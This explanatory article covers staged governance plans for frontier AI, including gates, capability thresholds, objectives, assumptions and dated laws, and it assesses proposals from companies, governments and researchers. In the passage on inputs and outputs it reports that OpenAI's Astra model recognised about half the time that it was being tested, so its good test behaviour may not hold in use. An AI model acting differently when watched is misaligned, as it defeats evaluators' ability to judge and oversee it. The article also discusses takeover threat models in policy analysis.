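# Staged governance plans for frontier AI deployment and how to assess them

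## What a staged governance plan is

A staged governance plan for frontier AI sets out what companies, governments, outside evaluators and international bodies will each do as AI systems grow more capable, in what order, and what must be true before they take the next step. Companies, officials, researchers and campaigners have all written such plans since 2023, and the plans address many of the same dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies, lists the three that come up most often: a model could help someone make a biological weapon, help someone carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research and so speed up the development of even more capable models.

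### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that people build on them. Under the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, frontier models "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore stop counting as frontier without changing, because newer models surpass it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability. It sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, and it treats the boundary as shifting with the tools and permissions a model receives. For example, a model with the passwords to a company's servers poses quite different problems from the same model when it can only chat.

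*Deployment* means making a model available for use within the company, by selected customers or by the public. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and was adding another 150 organisations. This counts as deployment even though the public could not use the model.

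The remaining terms are easier to grasp with a plan in view. Suppose a country has one company that builds frontier models, a public institute that tests them, and a ministry with power over the market. The company has trained a new model, and the three bodies agree on the following:

1. *In-house use.* Only the company's own staff use the model. Meanwhile the institute tests whether it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The model moves on when the institute has reported and, if the model can do this, when the company has shown the institute that its safeguards keep customers from using the ability.
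2. *Selected customers.* Two hundred vetted firms get access for six months. The company reports any serious misuse to the institute within three days. At the end of the six months the ministry decides whether to go on, and it may do so only if the company has fixed the cause of every misuse on record.
3. *General release.* Anyone may use the model. The institute repeats its tests after each major update, and the ministry can order a return to selected customers if a test goes badly.

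Each numbered item is a *stage*, a part of the plan with its own tasks that ends when a stated condition is met or on a set date. A *gate* is the decision point between two stages, with a condition that the parties must meet to pass. In-house use ends when a condition is met, so it could last a month or a year. The trial with selected customers ends on a set date, when the ministry must make a decision, but the condition about misuse determines what it may decide. The ability to break into a network unaided is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards.

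The *owner* of a task is the body answerable for it. The institute owns the testing. It should ask the two hundred firms for their opinions on the tests, which may be useful, but the firms are not to blame if the tests never happen. *Capacity* is the staff, money, technical access and legal power that an owner needs. If the institute has four testers and no right to examine the model, the gate cannot work as intended, because in-house use will either never end or end on the company's word alone.

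### Principles, laws and forecasts

A statement of principles does not assign anyone a task. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study of five American proposals, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a proposal that lacks the means to reach its goal "merely an aspiration". At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It opens by affirming their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI, but this affirmation sets no deadline. The UK government announced that sixteen AI companies had made a more exacting promise at the same summit. Those that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France. That promise includes a task, an owner and a date,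 and anybody can check whether the document exists.

A law is binding, while a plan need not be, but a law may supply only part of a plan. California's Senate Bill 53, which passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds. Developers choose where to set those thresholds, so readers can't tell from the statute alone when any safeguards begin. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act is more specific. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers in measurable terms, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

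A plan recommends a course of action, while a forecast only predicts what will happen. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has written both. Its 2025 report predicted dire outcomes from AI development, as Axios recalled in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Its *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay AI far beyond human ability until 2040, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Plans and forecasts are still hard to separate completely, because anyone who sets a date for a gate has to guess how fast models will improve.

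### Four kinds of plan

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. As of December 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives meaningful help to a person with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It counts as Critical if, for instance, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

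These gates are real, but the company itself writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve expressed some intention to have their conduct overseen. All twelve also provided for changing the policy later, which is reasonable while the science is young but lets a company change a threshold as a model approaches it.

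National plans and laws have a wider reach and usually a wider purpose. One example is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. In a paper for a hearing on the plan, the House Science Committee (2026) lists computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better evaluation of AI systems among the goals the plan shares with a congressional report. Only the last directly concerns whether a given model is safe to deploy, so a reader interested in deployment has to pick out the relevant tasks.

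An international agreement assigns tasks to states. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American side wanted the two countries to use the talks to share good practice in testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. This is still a thin plan because it has only a first date and two or three tasks.

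Researchers and campaigners can propose tasks for anyone, because their proposals bind no one. One example is *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), by the American advocacy groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. As Narayanan and colleagues summarise it, federal agencies would enforce existing consumer and competition law, Congress would prohibit some uses of AI outright, and companies would report serious risks swiftly and open their models and data to independent auditors. Such proposals are often clearer than negotiated documents about who should do what, but the people who write them have not had to find out whether the auditors exist or whether Congress would pass the bill.

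### Why work in stages

Developers learn what a new model can do only by testing it, so a rule set now for the safeguards a model needs in 2029 will probably be too strict or too lax. A gate postpones the decision until there is evidence. This only works if the tests find a dangerous ability before somebody misuses it. A test can understate what a model can do, for example if testers do not give it the tools or prompting that a determined user would. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven of the twelve policies. If testers do not try hard to do this, a dangerous model can pass the gate and be wrongly treated as safe.

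Institutions also take time to build. The World Internet Conference examined public information on the readiness of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). If a plan required all 24 to exchange such reports from its first day, most could not comply. It makes more sense to set up the reporting system in an early stage and make later steps depend on it.

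Governments may also be more willing to agree to a staged plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, verification could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. It argues that the alternative is worse. A government asked to accept all of this at once will very likely refuse, but it might accept a smaller first step and see how the other side behaves. American policy in late 2026 fits that expectation. President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same government had agreed to the dialogue with China, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that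 humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks records that understanding, so it was easy to give but is hard to use as a basis for further agreements.

If the first step is small, a party that wants nothing to happen can take it and then argue indefinitely about whether the others have met the condition for the next. Setting a date by which somebody must decide publicly and give reasons partly addresses this problem.

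### Why involve several parties

Companies know what they are training, how large it is and what their own tests have found, often months before anyone outside does. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) gives a practical reason to share some of this information early. If a company states before training which capabilities it expects and which internal and external teams will test for them, governments can compare that statement with what happened once the model is ready, and again at release.

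Governments can legally compel a company to hand over a document or delay a release. Outside evaluators cannot, and a company will seldom do either voluntarily when a rival is close behind. Evaluators are independent in that they have no product to launch, but their independence is fragile if they see only what the company chooses to show them. A government can give them a right of access that the company cannot withdraw, and they can in turn provide technical judgments that the government lacks the staff to make.

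The World Internet Conference proposes dividing the work according to each body's actual control over models and their uses, its access to information and its ability to respond. This is a sounder rule than assigning tasks by prestige. But each extra party adds a handover where a report can get lost, and if eight parties share responsibility for one gate, none of them may act on it in practice.

### From Bletchley to the end of 2026

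METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England that November. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. According to the UK government, they also promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework.

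In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called an important step, Fortune reported. In September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, covered in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and on 3 December it agreed the accord's first dates with the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. It also lists a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January, but only as an aim. Even with these dates, the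 accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

### What a judge of a plan must ask

Narayanan and colleagues analyze governance proposals with four questions: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They left out *when* because the proposals they looked at rarely discussed the order of steps. Order is central to a staged plan, so anyone assessing one has to ask what the plan is for, when each step happens, who does it, whether they can, and what happens when it fails.

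The invented plan above covers *when* fairly well. It is clear for now about *who* is responsible, but a responsible team can be disbanded. In 2023 OpenAI assigned some of its work on frontier risks to its Superalignment team, which it has since disbanded. A plan that names a team but no successor may leave the work without an owner. Whether the institute *can* run its tests depends on staff and access, which the plan doesn't mention. The ministry can order a retreat if a test goes badly after general release, but the plan sets no consequence for a company that hides a misuse during the trial with selected customers. The plan also doesn't state its purpose. The ministry would set the gates differently if the aim were to prevent cyberattacks than if it were to get a useful model to market with as little delay as is reasonable.

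## Stating the objective and the assumptions behind it

An objective should be specific enough that people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree when it hasn't been met. Suppose the minister in charge of the invented plan says its objective is "safe deployment". No company, official or campaigner would object, which is a bad sign. The phrase doesn't specify which harm the plan should reduce, by when, or how much of it the country will tolerate.

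"Safe" also covers several kinds of work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates three abilities: developing more capable AI safely, tracking and forecasting how risky a development is, and holding capabilities back when safety requires it. A ministry could do well on one and badly on another, for example by knowing how dangerous a model is but having no power to stop its release.

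### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

An *input* is what an organization puts into a task, such as money or staff. An *output* is the work it completes, such as an evaluation. An *outcome* is the change in the world that the work is meant to bring about, which in this field is usually preventing a harm.

An author has to pick a harm before rewriting "safe deployment" in these forms. Suppose the harm is criminals using a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the tester is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

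| Form | The aim in that form | What would show that it is unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Input | By October 2027, CAISI has a budget of $84 million a year and 184 staff | The budget and the payroll |
| Output | From then on, CAISI reports on every new frontier model's ability to break into a hospital network before the company releases it | A released model without a report |
| Outcome | In 2028, no hospital loses its computers to an attack that depended on a newly released frontier model | An investigation that traces such an attack to a model |

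The dates are invented, but the budget and staff figures are real proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that regards them as a minimum. They appear in its report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

The input is the easiest to check but proves the least, since 184 people without access to the models could not test anything. The output is better, but a body can complete an evaluation without learning what it needs to know. This happened with OpenAI's Astra model, which the company began to release in September 2026. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra detected around half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in the tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe,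 and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a plan that required only a completed evaluation, this would have counted as a success. It is safer to require a finding, so that the model moves to the next stage only if the testers report that they did not find the dangerous ability and that their tests would have revealed it.

The outcome matters most to people but is the hardest to measure. Someone has to establish that the attackers needed the model, and as Narayanan and colleagues point out, methods for tracing a harm to its root cause are not yet fully developed for AI. A year without attacks doesn't prove much either, because the criminals may have been busy elsewhere. With an engineered pandemic, nobody can wait for the outcome, so evaluators have to use an earlier sign, such as whether hired experts can still get dangerous instructions out of the model after a week of trying.

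A plan should state its aim in all three forms because failures in each become visible at different times. A missing budget is visible within months, while a failure to prevent attacks may take years to show. The US Government Accountability Office also looks for performance measures when it judges a national strategy. But a missed measure shows only that something has gone wrong. To find out what, the author needs to explain why the money should lead to good tests and why good tests should lead to fewer attacks.

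### How to find a plan's assumptions

Narayanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) first break a proposal down with their four questions about why, what, who and how. They then compare the answers to derive the conditions that must hold for the proposal to work. The answer to *why* includes a view about which risks matter and who should have the main responsibility for oversight. They compare *who* with *how* to check whether the named bodies exist and can use the tools the proposal gives them. They compare *why*, *what* and *how* to check whether those tools would achieve the aim even if the bodies use them well. If a proposal relies on incident reports, for instance, there must be a consistent way to report incidents.

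They sort the resulting assumptions into four types:

- *Factual* assumptions concern the state of the world, for example that criminals want to attack hospitals with AI.
- *Capacity* assumptions concern the skills and resources of the bodies involved.
- *Mechanism* assumptions concern whether a technique is feasible and effective.
- *Normative* assumptions concern values, such as the view that governments rather than companies should oversee frontier AI.

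The types of assumption depend on one another. The view that a government should oversee AI is of little use if that government can't hire anyone who understands AI. Sorting assumptions by type also helps an author decide what to do when one looks weak. Research can settle a factual assumption and money can fix a lack of capacity, but neither will resolve a dispute about values.

Narayanan and colleagues applied the method to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024. Besides *Zero Trust AI Governance*, they chose OpenAI's October 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk, which deals mostly with the company's own conduct. The third proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, is a paper by 24 scholars that recommends safety standards, disclosure to regulators and licences for the riskiest models. The fourth, California's Senate Bill 1047, would have required outside audits and made developers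 liable for serious harm if they had not taken due care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The fifth, a framework by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, would have an oversight body license models according to how much they could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It specifies no penalty for companies that break its rules.

All five assume that governing AI requires risk-management frameworks or standards, and that developers, users and governments must share information. Four assume that the government has enough technical talent for work such as setting standards. Four assume that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to do their job, and four assume that developers can turn general guidance into practice.

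This agreement leaves four of the five proposals exposed to the same risk, a shortage of competent auditors. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found poorly scoped audit standards and auditors who lacked independence, and other research on an American shortage of scientists and engineers. Adopting several of the proposals would worsen any shortage of auditors, because they would compete for the same people, but money spent on training auditors would help whichever proposal was adopted.

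The proposals have much less in common on techniques. Preventing the theft of models, marking AI-generated content, tracing harms to a model and monitoring the use of computing power each appear in only two or three. The only assumption about techniques that appears in four is that developers or regulators can identify and track risks before they turn into harms. Not all of these differences are disagreements, since a technique may be missing from a proposal only because it was not considered. The disagreement about oversight is real, since OpenAI's statement leaves it mainly to industry and the other four give it mainly to government. OpenAI's statement also concentrates on managing risks at deployment, while *Zero Trust AI Governance* and the scholars' paper spread this work across a model's whole life.

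Only Senate Bill 1047 assumes that a developer can shut a model down completely. A developer can shut down the copies on its own servers but not a stolen copy, which is the one people would most want to shut down. The assumption therefore depends on another one in the bill, that developers can prevent theft.

The proposals rarely put their steps in order, so a reader can't tell whether the 2023 plans for auditors to inspect models relied on enough auditors already existing or on more appearing later. A staged plan can remove this doubt by giving each assumption a date. For example, it might require that ten accredited audit firms exist before the second gate can open.

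### A current proposal worked through

A proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suits the method because it is recent and fairly specific. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation that go beyond the testing and audits Anthropic had called for in June. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes these principles in detail, and they fit the four questions as follows.

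- *Why:* to make the risks of AI "very small", in words quoted by thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, while keeping the benefits.
- *What:* the training, internal use and release of models at or near the frontier, and the use of each new model to improve the next one.
- *Who:* the developers, a government agency or testers it has accredited, independent evaluators inside the companies, and an authority with the power to block training, use or release.
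- *How:* compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits; access for the evaluators close to what employees have; safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities; and a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successor.

The aim assumes that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this by arguing that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. thezvi replies that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the outcome will be good if everyone does their job well. The plan also assumes that an agency can recruit people who are able to judge a frontier model and willing to block one, and that researchers can learn enough about a new model in 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models, which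 is a small first test of that last assumption. Astra is a reason for caution, because more time doesn't help much if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test.

The plan assumes that no developer in another country will build an equally dangerous model without such precautions. Its rules would bind companies under American law, so if that assumption is wrong, the risks would not become very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown is enough, though he never says so explicitly. Lifland believes that many years of slowdown are necessary and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Even if four successive models each triggered the full 90-day wait, and nobody used the time to make progress by other means, the waits would delay development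 by about one year, far less than Lifland thinks is necessary.

Lifland's argument itself assumes that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI pursue the aims its developers intend. If he is wrong, a short lead might be enough. If he is right, the plan can't reach its stated aim, but it could still reach a smaller one, such as catching dangerous models at American companies before release. Amodei would then have to lower the aim or add an agreement with China.

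### Low regret or survival

A plan's objective may be precise and still be the wrong one. Two publications from the summer of 2026 propose tests for whether an objective is the right one, and a measure that does well on one test can do very badly on the other.

The Institute for Progress was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but conflicting evidence about the effect. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its recent Mythos models improved faster than the previous trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Given this uncertainty, the Institute for Progress looks for *low-regret* measures, which nobody would have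 much reason to regret if the danger never came. Its five criteria ask that a measure:

1. target only those development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. not put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
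5. not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

More funding for CAISI easily meets the criteria, because a government that understands AI better can use that knowledge whatever happens. A voluntary pause by one company fails the fourth criterion, because its less cautious rivals would gain on it.

Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, published in June 2026, asks instead whether a plan would prevent catastrophe. Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, but he presents the argument as his own view. His subject is superintelligence, meaning AI so capable that whoever controlled it could overpower everyone else. He argues that such a prize would push every company and state to cut corners, and that a plan must get past three "filters":

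- *War.* A nuclear power that expects to lose the race may attack before its rival wins.
- *Misaligned AI.* Under pressure, developers will make AI only as safe as they must to keep it usable, and a superintelligence built to that standard would probably kill everyone.
- *A "nightmare singleton".* If someone does manage to control a superintelligence, that person or government could rule the world permanently, with no one able to remove them.

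On this account, technical safety research would not be enough even if it succeeded, because it addresses only misaligned AI. Nor would it be enough for a trustworthy company to win the race, because its government or a more ruthless rival would seize the project first. Amadori thinks only worldwide coordination to slow or stop superintelligence development, combined with broad public understanding of the danger, could overcome all three.

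The best reply to Amadori applies his standard to his own solution, a ban. One reader argued in the LessWrong discussion of *The Three Filters* that a ban would give way to the same competitive pressures, since any state or group that kept a secret project going could win everything. Amadori answered that governments aware of the stakes would treat a secret project almost as an act of war and would insist on verification good enough to find one. The reader replied that smaller states and private groups would eventually be able to try. Amadori agreed that a ban would not solve the problem indefinitely, but said it would give people decades to work out what to do. This defence is reasonable, but it relaxes his standard. If delay is enough to justify a ban, it may also justify a weaker measure that gives less time but is easier to get.

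Another reader compared the essay to politics as physicists might do it, with too much faith in a complete framework and too little respect for friction and caution in real governments. The essay's predictions about what states will do are open to this criticism. Its question of whether a plan addresses war or permanent dictatorship at all is easier to defend, since many plans don't.

The Institute for Progress is vulnerable for a different reason, which is that its criteria favour preparing for a danger over reducing it. For example, it wants CAISI to draw up guidelines with risk thresholds and responses, but does not recommend that the government or the companies commit to carrying them out. If the danger arrived quickly, the country might have excellent guidelines but no agreement to use them. The Institute asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential,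 but does not answer the question.

A further objection, from a reader of Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, is that one of the Institute's seven goals is to extend the American lead in AI, which seems to require more of the research that the Institute may later want to restrain. This is only partly fair. Most of the measures under that goal restrict China's access to chips or protect American models from theft and copying, and neither requires faster research at home. Still, the lead is supposed to allow time for safety, and none of the five criteria ensures that anyone will use the time that way.

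Which test applies depends on what a plan claims to achieve. If its objective is to keep hospitals running, the author can use the low-regret criteria to choose the first measures and need not explain how humanity will survive superintelligence. If it claims to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence, the author must address all three filters. That claim is too strong for a plan that contains only low-regret measures.

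### When the parties want different things

So far the plan has had a single author, but the parties who must carry it out will often want different things. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the responses to Amodei's September essay, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among developers in democracies, and eventually reaching some agreement that included China. The heads of several rival companies supported him. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each government was judging the proposal by whether it would come out ahead of the other, so better drafting would not have won over both.

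Some measures are useful to people with very different aims. For example, more information about how far companies have automated their research would give early warning to people who expect a rapid acceleration, and those who think the fear is exaggerated should want it as evidence. CSET supported well-designed transparency efforts in its report on a workshop on automated AI research, even though the experts there differed in their views and assumptions. Funding for government testing also has broad appeal. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, recommends $50 million to $100 million.

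Thresholds can also help when parties disagree about what will happen. Suppose one party expects automated research to make AI improve ten times faster and another expects no change. They can still agree that if progress passes a stated speed, companies must move staff and computing power from this research to safety work. The sceptic gives up very little by agreeing, since they expect the rule never to apply. This won't work with a government that expects the acceleration and wants it, because it would be agreeing to give up something it wants.

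Other agreements exist only because the wording is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI means, so opponents attack its supporters for things they don't want and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. Amodei wants a waiting period between models, among other rules. The Institute for Progress would shift resources away from the riskiest research once it crosses a threshold, and accepts that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, as a first step towards an international deal. All three could sign a statement in favour of pacing the frontier, but they would soon disagree about whether anyone had kept to it.

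A simple way to check whether the parties to a plan share an objective is to ask each one, separately and before signing, what event would convince it that the plan had failed. If one says "a model helps to shut down a hospital" and another says "a Chinese company overtakes us", they don't share an objective, even if they sign the same text. They may still agree on better security for models, since a stolen model could bring about both events. A vague statement of the objective can also be worth signing if its only purpose is to start talks.

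But it can't serve as a gate, because each side will claim that the condition has or hasn't been met, whichever suits it. The parties should instead write the unresolved question into the plan. For example, they could record that they disagree about whether a 90-day wait is long enough, ask CAISI to report on the first three waits by a fixed date, and agree to keep the 90-day wait until they have decided how to respond to the report.

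## Setting the stages, the conditions for moving on and the dates

Once the parties agree on what they want to prevent, they have to decide when each precaution starts and when a model can move to the next stage. Either can be tied to a date, a capability threshold, proof that safeguards or institutions are ready, or an event such as an incident. Most plans combine these types of condition, which have different weaknesses.

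### Four kinds of gate

A *date* is the easiest gate to check. Companies can budget for it, and a duty can begin without agreement on how dangerous a model is. But a date doesn't adjust to the pace of progress. If models improve faster than expected, the precaution comes after the danger, and if they improve more slowly, companies pay for a precaution nobody needs yet. The usual sign of failure is a postponement shortly before the deadline because someone who had to prepare has not done so.

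A *capability threshold* follows the danger more closely and restricts developers little while models stay harmless, but it depends entirely on the test. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers stop work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and they called defining failure one of the most difficult parts of their scheme. If the threshold is too low, companies will keep stopping unnecessarily, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts thought that companies should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which leaves open what counts as sufficient. A bad threshold can go unnoticed for months, until users get a model to do something that the testers could not, or several models in a row score just below the threshold.

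Under *proof of readiness*, a model can't move to the next stage until its safeguards work or the body that must supervise it exists. This suits irreversible steps, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. But a party that wants delay has a reason not to get ready, and one that wants speed may accept weak proof. One sign of failure is that the condition stays unmet while nobody works to meet it. Another is that the evidence consists of policies and committee minutes, with no results from attempts to break the safeguards.

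An *event* provides evidence that is hard to dispute and builds political support for measures that previously looked excessive. But something must go wrong first, so an event is a poor gate for harms as large as an engineered pandemic. Somebody also has to notice and report the event, and a company has a reason to define incidents narrowly if reporting one means stopping work. This failure becomes visible when journalists or victims keep finding incidents that the company never reported.

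A staged plan should state what happens if nobody acts by a deadline. The invented plan requires the ministry to decide after six months whether a model may leave the trial with selected customers, but has no rule for a missed date. The company will probably take silence as permission. Adding a sentence that keeps the model in the trial until the ministry decides would prevent that.

### Laws that run on dates

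The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on dates. Its duties for general-purpose models, the legal category that covers frontier models, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them or fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

The Act has separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. Most of these were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force from 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, though people sometimes describe it as a delay to the whole Act.

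Under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, the high-risk duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that the technical standards and guidance were available, and on the two later dates at the latest. The legislators kept the dates but dropped the condition. This gave companies certainty, but it means the duties will not start early if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

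New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Senate Bill 315 requires audits from 2028, about 18 months after it was signed. A delay like this is reasonable, since competent outside auditors may be scarce and 18 months allows time to train some. But setting a date does not ensure that anyone is trained, so a state could count the qualified audit firms halfway through and pay for training if there are too few.

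The start dates in New York and Illinois also don't depend on what a particular model can do. A developer whose model becomes dangerous in March 2027 has the same first audit date in Illinois as one whose model never becomes dangerous.

### How far models can move before the date

Assessors can test a schedule by comparing it with the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR measures this length with a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m/d* over a wait of *m* months. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute recently estimated *d* at about four months. At that rate, the horizon would double 4.5 times in the 18 months before the first Illinois audits, growing to about 23 times its initial length.

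The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR's own figures for it differ with the period.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | METR's January 2026 figure for the period since 2024 (89 days, rounded up) | 6 | 64 times |
| 4 months | Estimates from mid-2026 | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 | about 2.6 | about 6 times |

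Even on the slowest of these trends, auditors who start in 2028 will face models that can work alone for about six times as long as those the legislators had in mind. The Omnibus delayed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months. At the middle rate, the time models can work alone doubles four times in that period, a 16-fold increase.

The measure has several limits. METR warned in May 2026 that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and it had already put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 16 hours or more. A horizon 23 times as long would be about 370 hours, or nine working weeks, and METR's current tests could not confirm it. A model also succeeds only half the time on tasks at its horizon, which is far from dependable. Most of METR's tasks come from software and related work and have clear ways to score the result, so the horizon shows little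 about skill in a biology laboratory. A horizon 23 times as long also does not make a model 23 times as dangerous. The calculation is useful for spotting a schedule that is far too slow, but not for predicting what a model will do on a given day.

The pace at which a company's models reach its own thresholds offers a rough check on how often to review them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and had judged another model to be Critical by 1 September, about seven months later. Anyone who reviews thresholds once a year could therefore miss an entire level.

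### The last stage that never comes

The final stage of a plan often consists of tasks that nobody knows how to do yet, or that one of the parties does not want. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) sets out a four-phase plan to protect democratic institutions from AI. The first 24 months are for pilot projects and constitutional groundwork. Compulsory assessments follow, covering high-risk uses such as automated political advertising from month 24 to month 48, and medium-risk uses from month 48 to month 72. Procedures for learning from governance failures and for updating risk thresholds come only after month 72.

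Sahoo and Chhawacharia make a sensible case for phasing. Regulators lack technical skill at the start, companies resist, and the public doesn't yet see the risk, so small early successes can build support. That justifies starting with pilots, but not waiting six years to learn from failures, since the first failures will happen in the pilots. They also call for a yearly recalibration of thresholds, which the plan could schedule earlier. If the plan started in January 2027, its last phase would begin in January 2033. At a doubling time of four months, that is 18 doublings, or growth of more than 260,000 times. That figure is too large to be a meaningful forecast, and it shows only that nobody can schedule AI policy that far ahead in this way.

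Bargaining power is also weak in a late stage, because a company that gained market access in the second stage has little reason to help with the fourth. An author can check for this problem by listing the tasks with no owner, no budget and nothing due until the end. Those tasks should start on the first day with something small, and the reluctant party should not get what it wants until it has delivered. In the invented plan, the hardest task is probably withdrawing a model after general release. The ministry could make the company rehearse a withdrawal during the trial with two hundred customers and refuse general release until the rehearsal works.

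### How a company's capability gate works

Company safety frameworks use capability thresholds more than dates. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts nine of twelve companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Each total is one higher than in the March 2025 edition. xAI accounts for the increase on deployment and NVIDIA for the one on development.

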